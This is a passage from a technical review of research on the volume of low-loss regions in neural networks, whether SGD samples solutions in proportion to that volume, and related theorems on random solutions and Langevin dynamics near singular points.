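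When loss was measured on the same 60 MNIST images, a network trained on only those images had a much larger low-loss region than one trained on all 60,000. But its test accuracy was about 67%, compared with about 98% for the other network. CIFAR-10 and two other image datasets gave the same pattern. A few unusual directions are unlikely to explain it, because on MNIST the network trained on 60 images also had the larger average and minimum radius.

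This contradicts the claim that flatter solutions always generalise better, but it fits the Bayesian account. The network trained on 60 images has to keep only those images away from the boundaries between classes, while the other has to fit 59,940 more. With little data, the larger region is more probable even though it predicts worse. More data rules that region out, and the largest region left is a smaller one that fits all the data. Similarly, the posterior in the toy model of superposition moves from the 5-gon to the less degenerate 6-gon as the number of examples grows.

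The Occam bound also shows why we should not compare volumes across datasets. It divides ln(1/P), where P is the volume of a function, by the number of examples. A function learned from 60,000 examples can therefore have a ln(1/P) 1,000 times as large as one learned from 60 and still have the same guarantee.

For the image datasets, the largest radius that Fan and colleagues found was roughly proportional to D^α, where D is the number of training examples. For a fully connected network on MNIST, α was −0.18, so using 1,000 times as much data reduces the radius to 28% of its original value. Because the network has about 235,000 parameters, this lowers the volume by around 130,000 orders of magnitude. The exponent was −0.09 for a convolutional network on MNIST and −0.34 for a fully connected one on CIFAR-10. The exponent also depends on the method. Lowering the loss threshold to 0.01 changed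 it from −0.18 to −0.26 for the fully connected network on MNIST.

Two other tasks, arithmetic modulo 97 and classifying points on two-dimensional spirals, did not follow this pattern. Training on larger datasets sometimes found a solution with a smaller region than other available solutions had, though the differences were no larger than those between random seeds. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small regions could together have more volume than a few large ones. If so, measuring one region at a time would not show which kind of solution has the most total volume.

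Fan and colleagues show that rescaling does not change the area of the star-shaped region in a two-parameter example, but leave open whether this holds more generally. Without their scaling by layer, it does not hold in general. Multiplying n₁ parameters by α and dividing n₂ others by α maps straight lines to straight lines, so it maps one star-shaped region onto another and multiplies the volume by α^(n₁−n₂). The volume stays the same only if n₁ = n₂. For a hidden unit with 785 incoming parameters and 128 outgoing ones, doubling the incoming parameters and halving the outgoing ones multiplies the volume by 2^657.

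### Comparing networks trained on the same data

With the architecture and training data fixed, the volume of the low-loss region distinguishes normal networks from deliberately poisoned ones fairly reliably. Fan and colleagues found that adding mislabelled examples equal to only about 3% of the training set noticeably shrank the region, with a few exceptions on CIFAR-10.

The differences between ordinary training methods are smaller. On MNIST, smaller batches led to larger regions and higher test accuracy. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which lowers the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the current weights, also increased region size and accuracy. But plain stochastic gradient descent generally found smaller regions than AdamW, a variant of Adam, and had slightly higher test accuracy (97.9% compared with 97.7%). Among 50 networks that differed only in their random initialisation, the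 relationship between region volume and accuracy was noisy and depended on the task and the amount of data.

Grokking is a clearer exception. Fan and colleagues trained a network on a third of the sums modulo 97. Between 500 and 5,000 epochs, the training loss barely changed and test accuracy rose sharply, but the volume of the low-loss region shrank steadily. Cullen and colleagues found that the estimated learning coefficient fell as a similar network began to generalise. These results are compatible because a lower coefficient means that volume shrinks more slowly as the tolerance falls, and the region can still be smaller at a particular tolerance. But a larger region at a fixed tolerance is not a reliable sign of better generalisation, even within a single training run.

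## Does gradient descent choose solutions in proportion to their volume?

The volume of a low-loss region can help explain generalisation only if training is more likely to end in larger regions than smaller ones. This claim about training has a strong and a weaker form.

The strong form of this claim is that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) samples from the Bayesian posterior. Training a network many times from different random initialisations would then produce each function as often as drawing parameters at random and keeping only the draws that fit the training data. The weaker form is only about which region of parameter space training ends in. If one region has ten times the volume of another, training ends there about ten times as often, but the point it reaches inside the region need not be typical.

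The strong form is probably false. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives conditions under which it would hold. Gradient noise would have to be equally strong in every direction and the same at every parameter setting. SGD would then follow Langevin dynamics with a temperature proportional to the noise's strength, and at a temperature of exactly 1 it would sample from the posterior. Real gradient noise does not meet these conditions.

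*Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes a more limited connection between SGD and the Bayesian posterior. SGD with a constant learning rate first moves to an optimum and then bounces around it. With suitable settings, the distribution of the parameters it visits approximates the posterior near that optimum. This result does not establish which optimum SGD reaches.

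Barriers between regions are a problem for both forms. In the toy model of superposition, training never moved from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, although the posterior strongly favoured the 6-gon. We therefore have to measure how closely SGD follows volume in practice.

### Comparing SGD with the posterior, function by function

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, made the most detailed comparison. Their main experiment used a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, which learned to distinguish even from odd digits in MNIST:

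1. They trained the network on 10,000 images and stopped at the first epoch (pass through the training data) with no training errors.
2. They recorded its labels for 100 test images and treated this list of labels as the function the network had learned.
3. They repeated this a million times from new initialisations and counted how often each function appeared.
4. They drew a million functions from the posterior of the corresponding infinite-width Gaussian process.

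There are 2^100 (about 10^30) possible lists of labels. Yet a few tens of functions, the same ones in both samples, accounted for 90% of the probability. For these functions, the two probabilities typically agreed within a factor of ten. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples made up 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the posterior.

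The two distributions also correlated strongly for other optimisers, convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST and a recurrent network that classified film reviews. Adding max-pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small patch of an image, raised the probability of the lowest-error function both in the posterior and in training.

The figure of 10^30 makes this agreement seem more surprising than it is. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images are nearly independent, so the probability of a function is roughly a product of 100 probabilities, one for each image. The agreement therefore mainly shows that SGD and the Gaussian process get the same images wrong at similar rates.

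But methods with similar average errors can still find different functions. The neural tangent kernel, which approximates gradient descent with tiny steps on an infinitely wide network, had an average error of 1.69%, between those of the other two methods. In ten million draws, it never produced the functions that together accounted for 34% of the SGD runs.

The larger weakness is the use of a Gaussian process to approximate the real network's posterior. Nobody can sample that posterior directly with 10,000 training images, and the posterior of a finite-width network may differ from that of the Gaussian process.

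Skalse, a co-author of this work, relies on it in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* to defend the theory against the complaint that real networks do not learn by Bayesian updating. But in the discussion of that post, Murfet thought the gap between SGD and Bayesian learning was probably larger than Skalse did.

### Guessing weights until they fit

With very few training examples, we can sample the posterior of a finite network exactly by drawing parameters at random from the prior and keeping those that fit the data. The number of draws needed rises steeply with the number of examples. A classifier that labelled 32 two-class examples by coin toss would get them all right about once in four billion attempts.

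Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tried this with LeNet, a small convolutional network, on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used between 2 and 32 training examples and drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The network had over 10,000 parameters, so it could have fitted all the training examples and still misclassified 10,000 test examples. Yet the guessed networks generalised about as well as networks trained by SGD, and much better than linear models. Chiang and colleagues concluded that solutions that generalise well fill most of the space of solutions, and named this the volume hypothesis.

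Chiang and colleagues normalised the weights of each network, then compared only networks with similar losses. They normalised because multiplying the weights of a correct ReLU classifier by a large number lowers its loss without changing any predicted label. They state that SGD would do much better without the loss matching, because most guessed networks have higher losses. They also tried larger training sets with two search methods that use no gradients and found similar generalisation. As the researchers acknowledge, these results do not directly test the volume hypothesis, because both methods improve an existing solution step by step.

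Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the initialisation had put SGD at a disadvantage. Weights between −1 and 1 are unusually large for this network and produce large outputs. Once SGD labels every training example correctly, the loss is tiny and the gradients almost vanish, so training stops with some examples still close to the boundary between classes. They repeated the experiment with a standard initialisation, which scales the weights to the size of each layer. They obtained 2,000 networks by each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7.

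| Method | Weights between −1 and 1 | Standard initialisation |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 83.6% | 96.3% |
| Guess and check | 82.8% | About the same |

The initialisation hardly affects guessing because multiplying a whole layer of this network by a positive number doesn't change the labels it predicts. Both uniform initialisations therefore give the same prior over classifiers, and so the same posterior. SGD reached very different test accuracies from the two initialisations, so it cannot have been sampling from that posterior in both cases, which is direct evidence against the strong form.

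Two further experiments show that the difference does not come only from SGD lowering the loss for longer. Networks trained with SGD for just one epoch had normalised losses similar to those of guessed networks, but their average test accuracy was still higher at equal loss. When Peleg and Hein used guessed networks as starting points for SGD, almost all of them improved. The functions that generalise best therefore occupy only a small part of the solution space in this setting.

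Volume still accounts for a large part of the result. Always guessing one class would score about 50%, while a typical random solution scored about 83% with 16 training examples. On this task, the architecture provides most of the improvement over chance, and SGD adds about another 13 points.

Peleg and Hein also varied the width and depth of the networks. Wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD, but width had little effect on how well guessed networks generalised or on the probability that a guess fitted the data. Deeper networks were harder to fit by guessing, and the guessed ones generalised worse. With SGD, deeper networks generalised either worse or about the same. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, at least for training sets this small.

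### Estimating volumes with more data

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a different method and reached a more favourable conclusion in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, where entropy means the logarithm of parameter volume. They treated the parameters like particle positions and used molecular simulation techniques to estimate the parameter volume for each combination of training loss and test performance.

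Across four tasks, the states with the most volume at low training loss generally did better on test data than networks trained by SGD. The advantage was larger in narrower networks, and in one task it disappeared once the network was wide enough.

Later studies with related methods found that high-entropy and trained networks differ in ways that ordinary test accuracy does not reveal. In *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), both kinds of network learned modular arithmetic and then had to memorise noisy data. The high-entropy networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW fell to about 75%, so AdamW had not found typical solutions. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares gradient training to cooling a material so fast that it gets stuck in a poor arrangement, which would explain why networks can memorise long before they generalise.

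Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggested that the amount of data could explain why Peleg and Hein's results differed from those of Yang and colleagues. They tested ten-class training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, which are far too large for guess and check.

To make counting possible, Pakman and colleagues used networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. Their base model has one convolutional layer, one hidden layer of 64 units and 75,958 weights, so there are 2^75,958 possible networks. The aim is to estimate g(A, Q), the number of networks with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q. An ordinary random walk would almost never visit the rare networks that fit all the training data. The Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics, solves this by making the walk avoid combinations of A and Q in proportion to how common they are:

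1. Start with the estimate g = 1 for every combination, and a factor f of about 2.718.
2. Flip a few weights at random, typically three to nine, and compute the new training and test accuracies.
3. Accept the change with probability g(old)/g(new), or always if this ratio is above 1.
4. Multiply the estimate of g for the current combination by f, which makes the walk less likely to return there.
5. Once the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, replace f by its square root, reset the visit counts and continue. Stop when f is almost exactly 1.

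If one combination contains 1,000 times as many networks as another, random flips lead to it about 1,000 times as often. The visits even out only when its estimate of g is also about 1,000 times as large, so the final estimates give the relative numbers of networks. Pakman and colleagues divided the accuracies into overlapping ranges and ran a separate walk in each, with occasional exchanges between them. The largest run took nearly a billion steps per walk and about 27 days.

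Among networks with no training errors, g has a sharp peak at one test accuracy, so a random solution will almost certainly have an accuracy close to it. The table compares this peak with the results of gradient training for the base model on MNIST. Full-batch gradient descent uses the whole training set at every step.

| Training images | Random solution | SGD | Full-batch gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
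| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |

The advantage of SGD over a random solution fell from 27.4 percentage points to 11.7 and then 6.7. Pakman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a deeper network, a wider network and Fashion-MNIST. The next table shows the advantage of gradient training, in percentage points, for 30, 300 and 600 images.

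| Dataset and network | SGD | Full-batch gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 27.4, 11.7, 6.7 | 30.2, 16.6, 13.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 16.7, 6.5, 7.1 | 25.7, 8.3, 12.6 |
| MNIST, wider | 27.1, 14.9, 10.2 | 28.6, 15.4, 11.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 24.6, 7.3, 8.4 | 27.1, 14.4, 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 17.5, 6.1, 6.8 | 21.2, 11.3, 5.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 25.6, 14.9, 11.7 | 27.8, 15.5, 11.5 |

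The advantage fell in every case between 30 and 300 images. Between 300 and 600 it rose for the deeper network on MNIST with both training methods, and for the base and deeper networks on Fashion-MNIST with SGD. These rises are small compared with the standard deviation across SGD runs, which was often several points.

A shrinking gap in percentage points is weaker evidence than it appears, because the gap between any two methods must shrink as both approach 100% accuracy. We can compare error rates instead. For the base model on MNIST, a random solution made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 images, 2.0 times as many with 300 and 2.2 times as many with 600, so gradient descent's relative advantage grew. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4, so the trend depends on the dataset and on how we measure the advantage.

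The design also limits what we can conclude about ordinary networks:

- Real networks have continuous weights. The gradient training here used BinaryConnect, which updates continuous weights but uses only their signs to compute the outputs, together with the Adam optimiser. The "SGD" in the tables is therefore not the usual algorithm.
- Small batches often gave lower accuracy than full batches, so part of the small gap to SGD may reflect poor training. Peleg and Hein had found the same kind of problem in the earlier comparison.
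- The estimates of g cover only a ten-point range of test accuracy around the peak. With 30 images, gradient training reached accuracies far outside this range, so the method does not show how rare its solutions are.
- Even 600 images are only 1% of the MNIST training set.

The amount of training data relative to the size of the network could explain the disagreement better than the amount of data alone. Yang and colleagues' MNIST experiment used only 250 images, fewer than Pakman and colleagues' middle setting, but their network had just 362 parameters. That is about 1.4 parameters per image, compared with about 250 for the base model with 300 images. This explanation would also fit the finding that narrower networks have a larger high-entropy advantage.

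Mingard and colleagues found close agreement at 10,000 images, as we would expect if random solutions catch up with those found by gradient descent as data increase, but their result depends on the Gaussian process approximation. No experiment has yet measured the exact posterior of one ordinary network as its training set grows from a few dozen examples to thousands.

Pakman and colleagues also question whether an explanation should start from volume. Whether a solution generalises well depends on the true function, so the training set and the network alone do not determine which regions count as good. The bias of random networks towards simple functions does not depend on the true function, so they see the large volume of good solutions as a consequence of that bias when the true function is simple.

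### Proofs about random solutions

Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, study guess and check for matrix factorisation, which uses a product of weight matrices to recover an unknown low-rank matrix from a limited number of measurements. They prove that guessing generalises worse as the weight matrices become wider, and that gradient descent does better in this case. They also prove that guessing generalises better as more matrices are added to the product.

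The behaviour of random matrices explains why. Each entry of a product of two matrices is a sum over the hidden units. With very many hidden units and independent random weights, the entries behave like independent normal variables, so the measured entries give no information about the others. But in a long product of random square matrices, the largest singular value outgrows the rest, so the product is close to rank one. This agrees with the exact learning coefficients of deep linear networks, where extra layers gave low-rank maps more of the parameter space.

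Depth has the opposite effect here from the one Peleg and Hein found in image classifiers. Width made guessing worse in the theorem, made no difference in Peleg and Hein's experiments, and helped slightly in most of Pakman and colleagues' binary networks. So there is no general rule that larger networks make typical solutions better or worse.

Guessing can also provably work well in deep ReLU networks. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extends Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem about small teachers from discrete to continuous weights. With continuous weights, the exact copies of a small network inside a large one have zero volume, so Madhow and Wang instead count the weight settings near each copy and show that moving every weight slightly changes the function little.

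Suppose a network of width w and depth d can approximate the target, and we draw the parameters of a network of width W and depth D uniformly from those that fit the data. Apart from constants and logarithms, the probability of a wrong prediction on a new example is then at most

w·d·W·D / n.

The large network has roughly W²·D parameters. If W is 1,000 and w is 10, this bound requires about d/100 times as many examples as there are parameters, ignoring constants and logarithms. The user does not need to know w or d, because the bound holds for the smallest network that fits the target.

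The theorem also allows for some wrong training labels, even though the random solution has to fit them. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the error on new examples is at most about W·ε in a deep enough network with enough data. For a width W of 1,000, this bound is useful only if fewer than one label in 1,000 is wrong. In these settings, generalisation does not require any special property of gradient descent, but the proofs do not show that gradient descent finds typical solutions.

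### How noise can favour singular solutions

A theorem from August 2026 concerns the path of training itself. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies the equation

dX = −β∇V(X) dt + √2 dB,

where X is the list of parameters, V is the training loss, B is random noise of equal strength in all directions, and 1/β plays the role of the learning rate. The loss is analytic and never negative, and X starts at a point where it is zero. When β is large, the gradient keeps X very close to the set of zero-loss solutions, and the noise moves it along that set.

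Larsson first gives an informal example with two crossing valleys. For the loss V = x²y², the solutions are the two axes. Suppose X is near the horizontal axis, at distance s from the crossing:

1. The noise pushes X slightly off the axis, to a small height y, where the loss is s²y².
2. The gradient pushes it back towards the axis. The two effects balance when βs²y² averages ½.
3. Away from the axis, the gradient also has a component along the valley. It points towards the crossing and has size 2βsy², which averages 1/s.

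The pull gets stronger as X approaches the crossing and does not depend on β. In the limit of large β, X reaches the crossing and stays there.

With the loss x²y⁴, by contrast, X ends up on the more degenerate axis and keeps moving along it. This is the horizontal axis, where the learning coefficient is 1/4, compared with 1/2 on the vertical axis. On the vertical axis, a pull of 2/s brings X to the crossing. X then moves onto the horizontal axis and never goes back. The pull there is only 1/(2s), too weak to hold X at the crossing.

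The theorem extends this picture to any analytic loss. Larsson divides the solutions into sets by their local learning coefficient λ and multiplicity m. For each set, the theorem identifies a random process that should describe the motion in the limit of large β. This process continues until it leaves the area under study or reaches a more singular set, with either a lower λ or the same λ and a higher m. This suggests that training with this kind of noise moves through increasingly singular solutions until it reaches the most singular ones it can get to without leaving the zero-loss set.

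Larsson does not prove that X converges to this process, or that the motions on different sets join into a single one. The noise must also be equally strong in all directions, which rules out ordinary SGD. The result concerns the loss on a fixed training set, while Watanabe's theory uses the singularities of the population loss. The process also can't jump between separate solution sets, so the theorem doesn't support the claim that training chooses between them by volume.

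In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse had objected to the importance placed on crossings. Skalse had argued that in a two-parameter landscape with two crossing valleys, a random walk need not spend most of its time near the crossing. It will be near the crossing more often than near any other single point, but the rest of the valleys is much larger. Skalse added that an analytic approximation of such a loss would be flatter around the crossing, so a walk could easily get stuck there.

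The objection is correct for a loss such as min(|x|, |y|), whose valleys have the same width everywhere. We compare it with x²y² on the square from −1 to 1, where the low-loss region is the set of points with min(|x|, |y|) below δ for the first loss and |xy| below δ for the second. The table gives the share of each region that lies within 0.1 of the crossing in both coordinates. Points that close to the crossing make up 1% of the whole square.

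| δ | min(\|x\|, \|y\|) | x²y² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10% | 42% |
| 0.000001 | 10% | 69% |

A walk that covered each region evenly would spend these shares of its time near the crossing. For min(|x|, |y|), the share stays at 10% however small δ becomes. The crossing in this case has the same learning coefficient λ and multiplicity m as the rest of the valleys, so it is no more singular by these measures. For x²y², the share approaches 100% as δ shrinks, but so slowly that at δ = 0.001 the walk would still spend most of its time elsewhere. Skalse's objection therefore also has some force for analytic losses at realistic tolerances.

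Which case applies depends on how smooth the loss is. The curvature across the horizontal valley is the second derivative of the loss in the vertical direction. At the crossing, this derivative is zero because the loss is zero all along the vertical axis. If the loss has continuous second derivatives, the curvature across each valley must therefore approach zero as the valley nears the crossing. This is true of all analytic losses, but not of min(|x|, |y|), which has sharp corners.

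ReLU networks can have corners in their loss, so each crossing must be examined separately. One example is the single unit v·ReLU(ux) with positive inputs and the zero function as the target. For positive u, the loss is proportional to u²v², and the valley along the u-axis widens towards the crossing, as in Larsson's example. For negative u, the unit is inactive and the loss is zero for every v, so every point in that half of the plane is a solution. Larsson's theorem does not cover this case, and Larsson notes that networks with non-analytic units would need a separate theory.
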